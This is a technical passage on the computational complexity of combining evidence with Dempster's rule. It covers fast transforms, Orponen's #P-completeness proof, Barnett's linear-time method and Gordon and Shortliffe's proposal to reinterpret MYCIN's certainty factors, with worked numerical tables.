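| {a} | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| {b} | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| {a, b} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| {c} | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {a, c} | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| {b, c} | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the row for {b}, for example, the pass for a adds the 0.3 on {a, b}. The pass for c adds the 0.5 that {b, c} has accumulated by then, which brings the row to 0.8, the total mass on the three focal sets that contain b.

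Each of the three passes changes four of the eight values, so the transform takes 12 additions. Computing each sum separately would take 19, because it would not reuse partial sums. For example, the 0.5 on {b, c} is already the sum of the masses on {b, c} and on the whole frame, and the transform adds it to both {c} and {b}.

The transform counts no mass twice, because each mass can reach a given smaller set by only one path. The mass on the whole frame {a, b, c} is added to {a, c} in the second pass, which removes b, and from there to {a} in the third, which removes c. It can't reach {a} through {a, b}, because the pass for b is over by the time the pass for c begins. The program can process the hypotheses in any order, as long as it finishes one before starting the next.

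Suppose a second body of evidence, m₂, puts 0.5 on {b, c} and 0.5 on the whole frame. Its commonality is 1 for every subset of {b, c} and 0.5 for every set that contains a. The program multiplies the two columns of commonalities and then runs the three passes again, subtracting instead of adding.

| Set | Q₁ | Q₂ | Product | Mass before rescaling | Final mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
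| {a} | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.111 |
| {b} | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.167 |
| {a, b} | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.167 |
| {c} | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| {a, c} | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| {b, c} | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.333 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.222 |

For {b}, the pass for a subtracts the 0.35 on {a, b} from 0.80, which leaves 0.45. The pass for c then subtracts the 0.30 now on {b, c}, which leaves 0.15. Dempster's rule gives the same answer directly, because {b} is the intersection of {a, b} and {b, c}, and the product of their masses is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The 0.10 on the empty set is the conflict between {a} and {b, c}, and the program divides the other masses by the remaining 0.90.

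Kennes and Smets show that their transform is optimal among methods that fix the sequence of additions in advance, regardless of the masses. They count every addition, including additions of zero. They acknowledge that they do not treat mass functions that are mostly zero, which they describe as the most frequent in practice. In the example above, the first mass function has four focal sets and the second has two, so applying Dempster's rule directly takes only eight multiplications. Going through commonalities takes eight multiplications and 36 additions and subtractions.

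### Combining lists of focal sets

If a program stores mass functions as lists of focal sets, combining one that has f₁ focal sets with one that has f₂ takes f₁ × f₂ multiplications, whatever the size of the frame. The jaundice case took four multiplications for the first two findings and eight more for the third. Combining two bodies of evidence about Pathfinder's 51 diseases would take only 100 if each had ten focal sets.

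The result of one combination is an input to the next. Each new simple support function can double the number of focal sets, so the number of multiplications can also double with each finding.

| Findings combined | Focal sets, at most | Multiplications so far, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,044 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,148 |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | about 2.3 × 10^15 |

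The doubling stops once every subset of the frame is focal. On a frame of 20 hypotheses, combining one more simple support function takes at most about 2.1 million multiplications, however many findings came before it. The cost is therefore exponential in the number of findings or the number of hypotheses, whichever is smaller.

Chaveroche, Davoine and Cherfaoui (2021), in *Efficient Möbius Transformations and their applications to Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe the fast Möbius transform as the standard method for full tables, but they think lists are better in most cases, especially on large frames. The transform can be faster when almost every subset is focal. On a frame of 20 hypotheses, combining two mass functions with the transform takes about 32.5 million operations. Combining two lists of f focal sets each takes up to f² multiplications and f² additions, so lists need fewer operations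 up to about 4,000 focal sets each, or 0.4% of the roughly one million possible subsets. This count leaves out the time a program needs to check whether an intersection is already on the list.

The transform helps even less in a rule-based expert system, where each rule gives a simple support function. Combining one such function with a list of focal sets takes two multiplications per set, which is less computation than the transform needs even when all the subsets are focal.

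A prior probability distribution prevents this growth, because combining it with other evidence leaves mass only on single hypotheses. Barnett points out that combining a distribution with a simple support function takes time proportional to n, with at most one multiplication per hypothesis before rescaling.

The order in which a program combines the evidence doesn't affect the result, but it can greatly change the amount of computation. For 50 simple findings about 51 diseases, a program that starts with a prior needs at most 50 × 51 = 2,550 multiplications, apart from rescaling. A program that combines the findings first and adds the prior at the end could need 2.3 × 10^15. The exponential growth in computation is therefore a problem mainly for someone who has no prior, or who needs the combined belief function before adding one.

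### Barnett's claim and Orponen's theorem

In 1981, Barnett warned builders of expert systems against programming the formulas of Dempster-Shafer theory directly. Calculating a belief, plausibility or commonality from a mass function would generally take time exponential in the number of hypotheses, because the program would have to go through all the subsets or supersets of a set. Combining several mass functions would take even longer. In a footnote, Barnett wrote "I have not proved this" but added that the claim holds if a program implements the formulas directly.

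The warning about direct implementation was reasonable, but it does not establish that every program must take exponential time. Writing out a full table does take exponential time, because the table has 2^n entries. A doctor may want only the belief in one diagnosis, however, and a cleverer program might find that without producing the whole table. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) goes further than Barnett and calls Dempster's rule "inherently exponential" because one has to consider all possible subsets. But a program that combines short lists of focal sets does not consider all possible subsets, and the same survey later describes efficient implementations for evidence with suitable structure.

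*Dempster's rule of combination is #P-complete* (Pekka Orponen, 1990) proves that combining evidence with Dempster's rule is as hard as any problem in the class #P. This class contains counting problems, such as finding how many ways there are to make a logical formula true. No polynomial-time method is known for any #P-complete problem, and finding one would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

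Orponen found that calculating a single Bel(A) from a mass function takes only polynomial time. This is consistent with Barnett's result because the two measure time differently. Barnett measures it against n, the number of hypotheses, while Orponen measures it against the length of the input, which in this case is a table of masses. To find Bel(A), a program goes through the table once and adds up the masses on subsets of A. The number of steps is therefore proportional to the size of the table, but a table for only 20 hypotheses can have about a million entries.

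Combining many bodies of evidence is the hard problem. Fifty simple support functions about 51 diseases make a short input of 50 sets and 50 numbers, but their combination may have about 10^15 focal sets. The program has to compute these sets, so they don't count as part of its input.

### Counting solutions with Dempster's rule

To prove that combining evidence is this hard, one shows that a fast program for Dempster's rule would also be a fast program for counting the solutions of a formula. Consider this formula:

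(p or q) and (q or r)

The variables p, q and r can each be true or false, so there are eight assignments. The task is to count the ones that make the formula true.

We translate the formula into a frame with one hypothesis for each part in brackets, plus one extra. Let x₁ stand for "p or q", x₂ for "q or r", and z for the extra hypothesis. Each variable becomes a body of evidence that excludes the hypotheses whose brackets contain the variable. It puts mass 1/2 on what remains and 1/2 on the whole frame:

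- p is only in the first bracket, so it excludes x₁ and has mass 1/2 on {x₂, z}.
- q is in both brackets, so it excludes x₁ and x₂ and has mass 1/2 on {z}.
- r is only in the second bracket, so it excludes x₂ and has mass 1/2 on {x₁, z}.

Dempster's rule combines the three bodies of evidence by taking one focal set from each. Taking the smaller set corresponds to making that body's variable true, and taking the whole frame corresponds to making it false. Each of the eight combinations has mass 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

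| p | q | r | Intersection | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | {z} | true |
| true | true | false | {z} | true |
| true | false | true | {z} | true |
| true | false | false | {x₂, z} | false |
| false | true | true | {z} | true |
| false | true | false | {z} | true |
| false | false | true | {x₁, z} | false |
| false | false | false | {x₁, x₂, z} | false |

The intersection is {z} exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both excluded, which means that each bracket contains a true variable. This happens in five of the eight rows, so the combined mass on {z} is 5/8. Every focal set contains z, so there is no conflict and the masses don't need rescaling. Since {z} is a singleton, its belief is also 5/8.

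The same translation works for any formula of this kind, with any number of brackets joined by "and" and any number of variables in each bracket joined by "or". If the formula has v variables, then:

m({z}) = (number of assignments that make the formula true) / 2^v

Multiplying this mass by 2^v gives the number of solutions, so any method that calculated the mass in polynomial time could also count the solutions in polynomial time. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting solutions is #P-complete even for formulas without "not", so combining evidence is at least as hard.

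Pinto Prieto's University of Amsterdam dissertation, *Combining Uncertain Evidence* (2024), gives this version of the proof, which uses only simple support functions. Orponen's original allowed formulas with "not", so it needed bodies of evidence with more than one focal set besides the whole frame. Gordon and Shortliffe wanted to turn MYCIN's rules into simple support functions. Restricting each rule to one set and one number is therefore not enough to avoid the hard cases.

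The proof can also be read as a medical example in which x₁, x₂ and z are diseases and each finding has an even chance of being reliable. The belief in z is the probability that the reliable findings together rule out every other disease. Calculating it requires knowing how many combinations of findings would do so, and these combinations can overlap in complicated ways.

### What the theorem leaves open

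The theorem is about the worst case as both the frame and the number of findings grow. Thousands of findings are manageable on a small frame. The commonality of a simple support function is 1 for subsets of its focal set and 1 minus the degree of support for all other sets, so a program can write it down without a conversion. To combine 1,000 simple findings about ten hypotheses, the program can multiply 1,000 commonalities for each of the 1,024 subsets and then convert the result once, which takes about a million operations.

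The example above can also be solved this way. To find the mass on {z}, we need the commonalities of the four sets that contain z:

| Set | From p | From q | From r | Combined commonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {z} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {x₁, z} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| {x₂, z} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| {x₁, x₂, z} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

The mass on {z} is 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8. With 20 variables instead of three, but still two brackets, we would need four commonalities rather than a million assignments.

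The time needed to combine evidence also depends on the type of evidence. Pinto Prieto shows that combination takes polynomial time if all the focal sets other than the whole frame are limited to a fixed size. For example, if every finding about Pathfinder's diseases points to one or two of them, every intersection other than the whole frame also contains at most two. There are only 1,326 sets of one or two diseases, so the list of focal sets stays short. But the problem remains #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P, if every finding excludes at most three hypotheses. Combining tests that rule out a few diseases can therefore take much longer than combining tests that point to a few. Barnett's method combines evidence for or against single hypotheses in linear time.

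Some questions also take little computation to answer, even when computing the whole belief function takes a lot. The plausibility of a single hypothesis equals its commonality, because a set overlaps {h} exactly when it contains h. Commonalities multiply, so a program needs just one multiplication per hypothesis for each finding. To get the actual plausibilities, it would also need the factor K, which depends on the conflict and can be as hard to calculate as a belief. But K is the same for every hypothesis, so the program can rank the hypotheses by plausibility without it.

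In the example, z has a relative plausibility of 1, while x₁ and x₂ each have 1/4. The multiplications are the same as a Bayesian would do with equal priors. A doctor who only wants to know which disease is most plausible can therefore use belief functions with the same amount of computation as Bayesian updating, though the ranking contains no more information than the Bayesian one. The extra computation comes from calculating beliefs, which is where the two theories differ.

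The theorem also applies only to exact answers, and random sampling can estimate many beliefs with much less computation. Probabilities can also be hard to compute in the worst case. In *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, Cooper (1990) proved that exact inference in networks of many connected variables is NP-hard. But on a single frame of n mutually exclusive hypotheses, Bayesian updating with k findings always takes k × n multiplications, while no known method calculates exact Dempster-Shafer beliefs in polynomial time in every case.

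### Using the structure of the focal sets

Since the worst case is hard, recent work on exact methods has looked for patterns in the evidence that reduce the computation. One simple method is to merge hypotheses that are always in the same focal sets, which loses no information. In the jaundice case, each focal set contains either both gallstone and pancreatic cancer or neither, so a frame of three hypotheses gives the same results as a frame of four. Merging can be very effective on a large frame with few findings. Three simple findings divide Pathfinder's 51 diseases into at most eight groups, because each finding's focal set either includes a disease or leaves it out. A full table for eight groups has 256 slots instead of 2 × 10^15.

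The program can also save work when a body of evidence puts no mass on the whole frame. Any hypothesis outside all of its focal sets is then impossible, so the program can delete it before combining the evidence. Chaveroche and colleagues credit both ideas to earlier researchers and describe them as ways to make the frame small enough for the fast Möbius transform.

Their own method avoids calculating the same commonality more than once. The commonality of a set depends only on which focal sets contain it. In the three-hypothesis example, {c} and {b, c} both have commonality 0.5, because the only focal sets that contain c are {b, c} and the whole frame, and both also contain b. Similarly, {a, c} has the same commonality as the whole frame, which is the only focal set that contains both a and c.

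It is therefore enough to calculate one commonality for each group of sets contained in the same focal sets. The largest set in each group is the intersection of those focal sets. Chaveroche, Davoine and Cherfaoui (2020), in *Focal points and their implications for Möbius Transforms and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, call these intersections focal points. The example has six: ∅, {a}, {b}, {a, b}, {b, c} and the whole frame. Two of them, ∅ and {b}, are not focal sets, so listing only the focal sets would not be enough to define the commonality function.

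Saving two sets out of eight is a small gain, but the gain can be greater on larger frames because the number of focal points depends on the focal sets and not directly on the size of the frame. Four focal sets have at most 15 different intersections, even on a frame of 51 hypotheses. The transforms in the 2021 paper use only focal points or similar small families of sets, and Chaveroche and colleagues prove that they always need fewer operations than the fast Möbius transform. In favourable cases, the number of operations is proportional to the number of hypotheses times the number of sets in the family.

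For some combinations, using focal points takes more computation than combining the mass functions directly. Suppose a mass function on 51 hypotheses has 51 focal sets, each omitting a different hypothesis. The intersections of these sets include every subset except the whole frame, which gives more than 2 × 10^15 focal points. Combining two such functions directly from their lists takes only 51 × 51 = 2,601 multiplications. Focal points are useful mainly when there are few of them, or when someone needs the commonalities for another purpose.

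Splitting a mass function into simple components that would produce it when combined can help with evidence that is not independent. Chaveroche, Davoine and Cherfaoui (2021) give an exact method for this in *Efficient exact computation of the conjunctive and disjunctive decompositions of D-S Theory*. In some cases, the number of operations it needs grows only in proportion to the number of focal sets, which could make it usable on frames of more than a few dozen hypotheses. These results are operation counts, so they do not directly give running time, which also depends on how quickly a program can find and compare sets.

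### Compiling the evidence in advance

If combining evidence by Dempster's rule is a form of counting, programs that count the solutions of logical formulas can also combine evidence. Provan (1989), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Dempster Shafer Theory*, had already expressed belief functions as logical formulas with probabilities attached and shown that the parts of these formulas must not overlap. Otherwise, adding their probabilities would count some of the belief twice.

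Pinto Prieto uses weighted model counting, which gives a weight to each assignment of truth values to a formula's variables and adds up the weights of the assignments that make the formula true. Each finding has a variable that is true if the finding applies. Each pair of a finding and a hypothesis has a variable that records whether the finding rules out the hypothesis. Each hypothesis has a variable that is true if no finding rules it out.

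Pinto Prieto gives an example with three hypotheses and two findings. One finding supports {a, b} to degree 0.7, and the other supports {b, c} to degree 0.45. The formula has 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 variables, but only four assignments satisfy it, because the choice of findings determines the values of the other variables.

| Findings that apply | Surviving hypotheses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| both | {b} | 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.315 |
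| first only | {a, b} | 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385 |
| second only | {b, c} | 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 |
| neither | {a, b, c} | 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165 |

The program finds a mass by fixing which hypotheses survive and adding up the weights of the matching assignments. For the belief in {a, b}, it requires only that c does not survive, which leaves the first two rows and a total of 0.7. For the commonality of {a}, it requires only that a survives, which leaves the second and fourth rows and a total of 0.55. When findings conflict, the program must also subtract the weight of the assignments in which no hypothesis survives, then rescale.

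Counting this way is no faster in itself, since a formula with 50 findings can have 2^50 satisfying assignments. The gain comes from compiling the formula first, which means rewriting it as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates that gives the answer in one pass. The inputs of each "and" gate share no variables, so the program can multiply their totals. At most one input of each "or" gate can be true at a time, so the program can add their totals without counting anything twice.

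Compiling the circuit may take exponential time, but the circuit depends only on the focal sets, so a program can compile it once and reuse it whenever the degrees of support change. To ignore a finding, the program sets that finding's degree of support to 0.

Pinto Prieto illustrates this with a system that helps air traffic controllers explain landing problems. The frame has four possible causes: the weather, the runway, the aircraft's flight control sensors and the pilot. For one flight, the system has support of 0.75 for the weather or the runway, 0.6 for the sensors or the pilot, and 0.8 for the runway or the sensors. The first two findings conflict, so the system removes 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 of the mass and divides the rest by 0.55. The belief in a runway problem is then 0.24/0.55, or about 0.44, and the belief in a problem with the runway or the sensors is 0.8.

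If the weather service reports that a storm will arrive later than expected, the controllers can drop the first finding. The belief in a runway problem then falls to 0, because no remaining combination of findings points to the runway alone. The belief that the problem is in the runway or the sensors stays at 0.8. The program computes these values by changing the weights in the existing circuit.

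The method requires knowing all the possible focal sets in advance, and a finding about any other set means compiling again. It also works only for simple support functions, although Pinto Prieto thinks it could be extended. The most important limit is that the circuit may be exponentially large, in which case every later pass through it takes exponential time too. Pinto Prieto proves that both compiling and counting take polynomial time when the focal sets form a tree, but for other evidence the cost depends on the particular sets. The case for the method is theoretical and includes no measured run times.

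A rule-based expert system would meet the first two conditions. Its builders write the rules before anyone uses it, so they know which set each conclusion supports, and a rule whose premises fail for a patient has a support of 0. They could have spent days compiling a rule base if that made each consultation fast. But the general theory of compiling formulas into such circuits came well after MYCIN. Whether the circuit for a real medical rule base would fit into memory also depends on how the sets in its conclusions overlap.

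## Rules about single hypotheses and the linear-time method

Evidence about arbitrary sets of hypotheses can be very slow to combine, but a typical MYCIN rule counts for or against a single hypothesis, such as an organism being *Pseudomonas*. Barnett found a way to calculate exact beliefs from evidence of this kind in time proportional to the number of hypotheses. Gordon and Shortliffe then proposed using his method in MYCIN in place of certainty factors.

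### Certainty factors

A MYCIN rule has a list of conditions, a conclusion and usually a certainty factor between −1 and 1. A factor of 1 means the conditions prove the conclusion, and −1 means they disprove it. If the conditions are themselves uncertain, MYCIN takes the lowest certainty factor among them and multiplies it by the rule's factor. For example, a rule with a factor of 0.7 contributes 0.35 if its least certain condition has a factor of 0.5. MYCIN generally treats a condition as unknown if its factor is 0.2 or less, which stops the program from following up very weak evidence.

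MYCIN's developers first tried to use ordinary probabilities, according to their retrospective chapter, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. Many AI researchers of the time had doubts about probability, mostly because of its practical limitations, according to *The Certainty Factor Model* (2016). One limitation was that Bayes' theorem needs many estimates. Pathfinder, for example, needed thousands.

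Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, criticised MYCIN's scheme but agreed that most realistic applications of Bayes' theorem need an unmanageable number of estimates, even if one assumes that the findings are independent. In a memo of January 1976, Shortliffe compared five alternatives to the scheme and favoured a compromise that added prior probabilities. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN's decisions were already very good. Some developers also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule instead of two or more.

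When two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combines them like this:

x + y − xy

Two rules with factors of 0.4 and 0.7 combine to give 0.82, because the first leaves 0.6 of the doubt and the second removes 70% of that. Hooper's formula for two witnesses gives the same result. Two negative factors combine the same way, with a minus sign in front of the result. Many weak rules can add up to near certainty. For example, ten rules with a factor of 0.3 each give 0.97.

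MYCIN originally handled conflicting rules by pooling the evidence for a conclusion, pooling the evidence against it, and subtracting. This gave too much weight to a single dissenting rule. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring the support to 0.999, but one unfavourable rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just below the threshold of 0.2. In about 1977 the developers adopted a new formula by Bill van Melle for factors of opposite sign:

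(x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))

The same evidence now gives 0.199/0.2, or 0.995. The new formula also let the program store one running total for each conclusion instead of two.

### What a certainty factor means

The original definition of a certainty factor was probabilistic. For favourable evidence, it was the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

(P(h given e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

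Adams pointed out that certainty factors can rank hypotheses wrongly. Suppose a finding raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first disease is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.5 and the other's is 0.75. The developers defended leaving out priors by arguing that when there are many candidate organisms, each has a small prior, so its certainty factor is close to its probability given the evidence. They acknowledged that MYCIN also used the scheme for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5.

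Adams also showed that the formula for combining certainty factors of the same sign follows from probability theory, but only under very strict independence assumptions. Under those assumptions, if a disease has a prior of 1/11 and one finding supports it to degree 0.7, a second finding can't support it to a degree above 0.0375 without pushing a probability above 1. MYCIN's experts chose their numbers without applying this limit.

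*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) shows that the original definition contradicts the combining formulas, and argues for keeping the formulas and changing the definition. A certainty factor then becomes a rescaled likelihood ratio for the hypothesis against its negation. One rescaling that fits van Melle's formula is:

- CF = 1 − 1/λ, if the likelihood ratio λ is at least 1
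- CF = λ − 1, if λ is less than 1

Combining certainty factors is then the same as multiplying likelihood ratios. A factor of 0.4 corresponds to a ratio of 1/0.6, and a factor of −0.8 to a ratio of 0.2. Their product is 1/3, which corresponds to a combined factor of −0.667, the same result as van Melle's formula gives. On this reading, MYCIN applied Bayesian updating to each hypothesis separately, without priors.

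### Barnett's method

Barnett requires each item of evidence to support either a single hypothesis or its negation. Evidence against a hypothesis supports the set of all the others, so a frame of 51 diseases allows only 102 focal sets besides the whole frame.

Barnett thought this form of evidence would arise naturally when a program splits a large problem into small questions. In his example, a host wants to play the right music for a dinner guest. The host can treat the style, the instruments and whether the music should be vocal or instrumental as separate questions, and look for evidence for and against each option.

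The method begins by pooling the evidence for each hypothesis i and, separately, the evidence against it:

- fᵢ = 1 − Π (1 − s), over the degrees of support s for hypothesis i
- aᵢ = 1 − Π (1 − s), over the degrees of support s against hypothesis i

Each product has one factor per finding, so this step takes time proportional to the number of findings. MYCIN combined certainty factors of the same sign in exactly this way.

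Next, Dempster's rule combines the two totals for each hypothesis. The conflict is fᵢaᵢ, and rescaling leaves three masses that sum to 1:

- pᵢ = fᵢ(1 − aᵢ) / (1 − fᵢaᵢ), on {i}
- cᵢ = aᵢ(1 − fᵢ) / (1 − fᵢaᵢ), on every hypothesis except i
- rᵢ = (1 − fᵢ)(1 − aᵢ) / (1 − fᵢaᵢ), on the whole frame

The letters stand for *pro*, *con* and *residue*. Barnett also writes dᵢ for cᵢ + rᵢ, the mass not committed to hypothesis i. *An Efficient Triplet-based Algorithm for Evidential Reasoning* (2012) calls mass functions of this form dichotomous.

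The remaining task is to combine the n sets of three masses. Barnett's formula for the rescaling constant K is:

1/K = Σ p_q × Π dᵢ (over all i except q) + Π dᵢ − Π cᵢ

The sum runs over every hypothesis q, and the last two products run over the whole frame.

### Why the sum factorises

Dempster's rule takes one focal set from each mass function and intersects them. Each hypothesis has a mass function with three focal sets, so n hypotheses give 3^n possible selections, and 1/K is the total product mass of the selections whose intersection isn't empty. For 51 diseases there are about 2.2 × 10^24 selections, but they follow a simple pattern.

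If two mass functions contribute their singletons, the intersection is empty, because two different hypotheses can't both be true. If only one contributes its singleton, {q}, the intersection is always {q}. Each of the others can then contribute either "not i" or the whole frame, since both contain q. For three hypotheses with q = 1, the four possible selections have a total mass of:

p₁(c₂c₃ + c₂r₃ + r₂c₃ + r₂r₃) = p₁(c₂ + r₂)(c₃ + r₃) = p₁d₂d₃

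With 51 hypotheses, the same step replaces a sum of 2^50 products with a single product of 51 numbers. This works because the choice for one hypothesis doesn't restrict the choices for the others, so the sum contains every possible combination.

In the other case, no mass function contributes a singleton, so each hypothesis is either excluded or left in. These selections have a total mass of Π dᵢ. The intersection is empty only if all the hypotheses are excluded, so the formula subtracts the mass of that selection, Π cᵢ.

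The linear-time method doesn't work for evidence about arbitrary groups of hypotheses. In the proof that Dempster's rule can count the solutions of a formula, one finding excluded x₁ and x₂ together, but each could also be excluded by another finding. A program can't consider x₁ and x₂ separately there, because a single choice affects both.

The masses follow from the same reasoning. For a set A with at least two members, every hypothesis outside A must be excluded and every hypothesis in A must be left in:

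m(A) = K × Π rᵢ (over A) × Π cᵢ (outside A)

A single hypothesis q can get mass in two ways, through direct support or through the exclusion of all the others:

m({q}) = K × [p_q × Π dᵢ (over all i except q) + r_q × Π cᵢ (over all i except q)]

The belief in A adds up all the selections whose intersection is a non-empty subset of A:

Bel(A) = K × [Σ p_q × Π dᵢ (over all i except q) + Π cᵢ (outside A) × Π dᵢ (over A) − Π cᵢ (over all i)]

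The sum is over each q in A. The middle product covers the selections with no singletons, in which every hypothesis outside A must be excluded and each hypothesis in A may or may not be excluded.

A program can calculate Π dᵢ over the whole frame once and then divide by d_q whenever it needs to leave out hypothesis q. The division fails only if d_q is 0, which means the evidence has proved q. No calculation is then necessary unless the evidence has also proved another hypothesis. For 51 diseases, calculating K takes about 200 arithmetic operations, and calculating the belief in any chosen set takes a similar number.

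The method takes linear time to answer each question, but not to compute the whole belief function. The program computes each answer from 3n stored numbers, three for each hypothesis. If a finding changes, the program needs to update the three numbers for only one hypothesis.

Cleckner (1985), in *Tactical Evidential Reasoning*, tested Barnett's method in a program for military intelligence analysts, using evidence about which route an enemy would take. In 320 kilobytes of memory, the program could handle 1,000 hypotheses with this method and nine with full Dempster-Shafer theory. The limit of nine was partly due to how Cleckner wrote the full version, because a table of the masses alone for 15 hypotheses takes only 262 kilobytes. However, a full table for 20 hypotheses would not have fit in that memory in any program.

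### Reading certainty factors as masses

Gordon and Shortliffe noticed in 1984 that MYCIN's rules already met Barnett's restriction. They proposed treating a certainty factor of 0.4 for *Pseudomonas* as a mass of 0.4 on {*Pseudomonas*}, with the other 0.6 on the whole frame. A factor of −0.8 would become a mass of 0.8 on all the other organisms and 0.2 on the frame. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes the rules as separate from the inference engine that applied them, so the developers could have changed how the engine combined evidence without rewriting the rules.

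The table below compares the two schemes on pairs of rules. The first two examples are Gordon and Shortliffe's.

| Rules | MYCIN | Masses under Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.7 for *Pseudomonas* | 0.82 | 0.82 for, 0.18 on the frame |
| 0.4 for and 0.8 against *Pseudomonas* | −0.667 | 0.118 for, 0.706 against, 0.176 on the frame |
| 0.8 for and 0.8 against *Pseudomonas* | 0 | 0.444 for, 0.444 against, 0.111 on the frame |
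| 0.4 for *Pseudomonas*, 0.7 for *Streptococcus* | 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.167 and 0.583, with 0.25 on the frame |

The schemes agree when the rules all support a hypothesis or all oppose it. When the rules conflict, MYCIN reports support only for the side with stronger evidence, while Dempster's rule keeps reduced support for both. Gordon and Shortliffe preferred Dempster's rule because it distinguishes strong evidence on both sides from no evidence, whereas MYCIN gives 0 in either case.

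The two answers in the second row still imply the same likelihood ratio. *Pseudomonas* has a plausibility of 0.294 and its negation 0.882, a ratio of 1 to 3, which is also the ratio behind MYCIN's −0.667. Dempster's rule therefore preserves the information in MYCIN's number and adds a measure of how much support the hypothesis and its negation each have.

The last row shows a larger difference. MYCIN keeps a separate total for each organism, so evidence for *Streptococcus* does not change the total for *Pseudomonas*. Under Dempster's rule, evidence for each organism lowers the support for the other.

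### Eight rules about three organisms

Gordon and Shortliffe worked through a case where eight rules apply to one infecting organism, which must be *Pseudomonas*, *Staphylococcus* or *Streptococcus*. The next table lists the rules and the numbers Barnett's method derives from them.

| Organism | Rules for | Rules against | f | a | p | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pseudomonas* | 0.3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.064 | 0.786 | 0.150 |
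| *Staphylococcus* | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.318 | 0.545 | 0.136 |
| *Streptococcus* | 0.4, 0.3 | none | 0.58 | 0 | 0.580 | 0 | 0.420 |

For *Pseudomonas*, the rules against it give a = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.84. The conflict with the one favourable rule is 0.3 × 0.84 = 0.252, so p = 0.3 × 0.16 / 0.748 = 0.064.

The values of d are 0.936, 0.682 and 0.420. The constant K then comes from four terms, because the product of the three c values is 0:

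1/K = 0.018 + 0.125 + 0.370 + 0.268 = 0.78, so K = 1.28

The first three terms are the selections in which *Pseudomonas*, *Staphylococcus* or *Streptococcus* contributes its singleton. The fourth is the product of the three d values.

*Streptococcus* gains belief in both ways a single hypothesis can. Direct support contributes 0.370, and the exclusion of the other two organisms contributes 0.42 × 0.786 × 0.545 = 0.180. Multiplying their sum by K gives a belief of 0.704. The other two organisms gain nothing by exclusion, because no rule counts against *Streptococcus*.

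| Organism | MYCIN's certainty factor | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pseudomonas* | −0.77 | 0.024 | 0.078 |
| *Staphylococcus* | −0.33 | 0.160 | 0.229 |
| *Streptococcus* | 0.58 | 0.704 | 0.816 |

Gordon and Shortliffe give the same figures except for the belief in *Pseudomonas*, which is 0.023 in their version because they rounded intermediate results. The remaining mass is 0.044 on {*Pseudomonas*, *Streptococcus*}, 0.058 on {*Staphylococcus*, *Streptococcus*} and 0.011 on the whole frame.

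*Streptococcus* does better than under MYCIN's scheme because the evidence against its rivals now counts in its favour, but the order of the three organisms is the same. Ranking by plausibility always gives the same order as ranking by certainty factor unless some of the evidence is conclusive, because Barnett's formulas make the plausibility of each hypothesis proportional to (1 − a)/(1 − f), the likelihood ratio behind its certainty factor. Gordon and Shortliffe's proposal would therefore have changed the sizes of MYCIN's numbers, but not which organism looked most plausible.

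The sizes of the certainty factors mattered in MYCIN, because it recommended treatment for a group of leading organisms and ended the group at the largest gap between their certainty factors. In 1979, two members of the team, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the certainty factors in the rules to coarser scales. Their results suggest that the treatment would often have stayed the same with less precise numbers.

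| Positive values allowed | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 9 | 3 |

The team thought this happened because MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, a single rule often settled a conclusion, and one drug could treat many organisms. The experiment used only ten cases, and it changed the numbers in the rules but not the way MYCIN combined them. Still, it suggests that a more principled scheme had little room to improve the program's advice.

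With belief functions, the developers would also have had to decide whether the program should act on belief, plausibility or something in between, and Barnett conceded that nobody had a good answer. MYCIN did not raise this question because it compared single numbers instead of intervals.

### Whether MYCIN's hypotheses exclude one another

The hypotheses in a frame must exclude one another. Barnett doubted that MYCIN's do, because the natural frame is the set of possible infections and a patient can have several at once. Making each combination of infections a hypothesis would enlarge the frame exponentially, as it would for INTERNIST's diseases, so even a linear-time method would be slow. Experts would also find it harder to write the rules.

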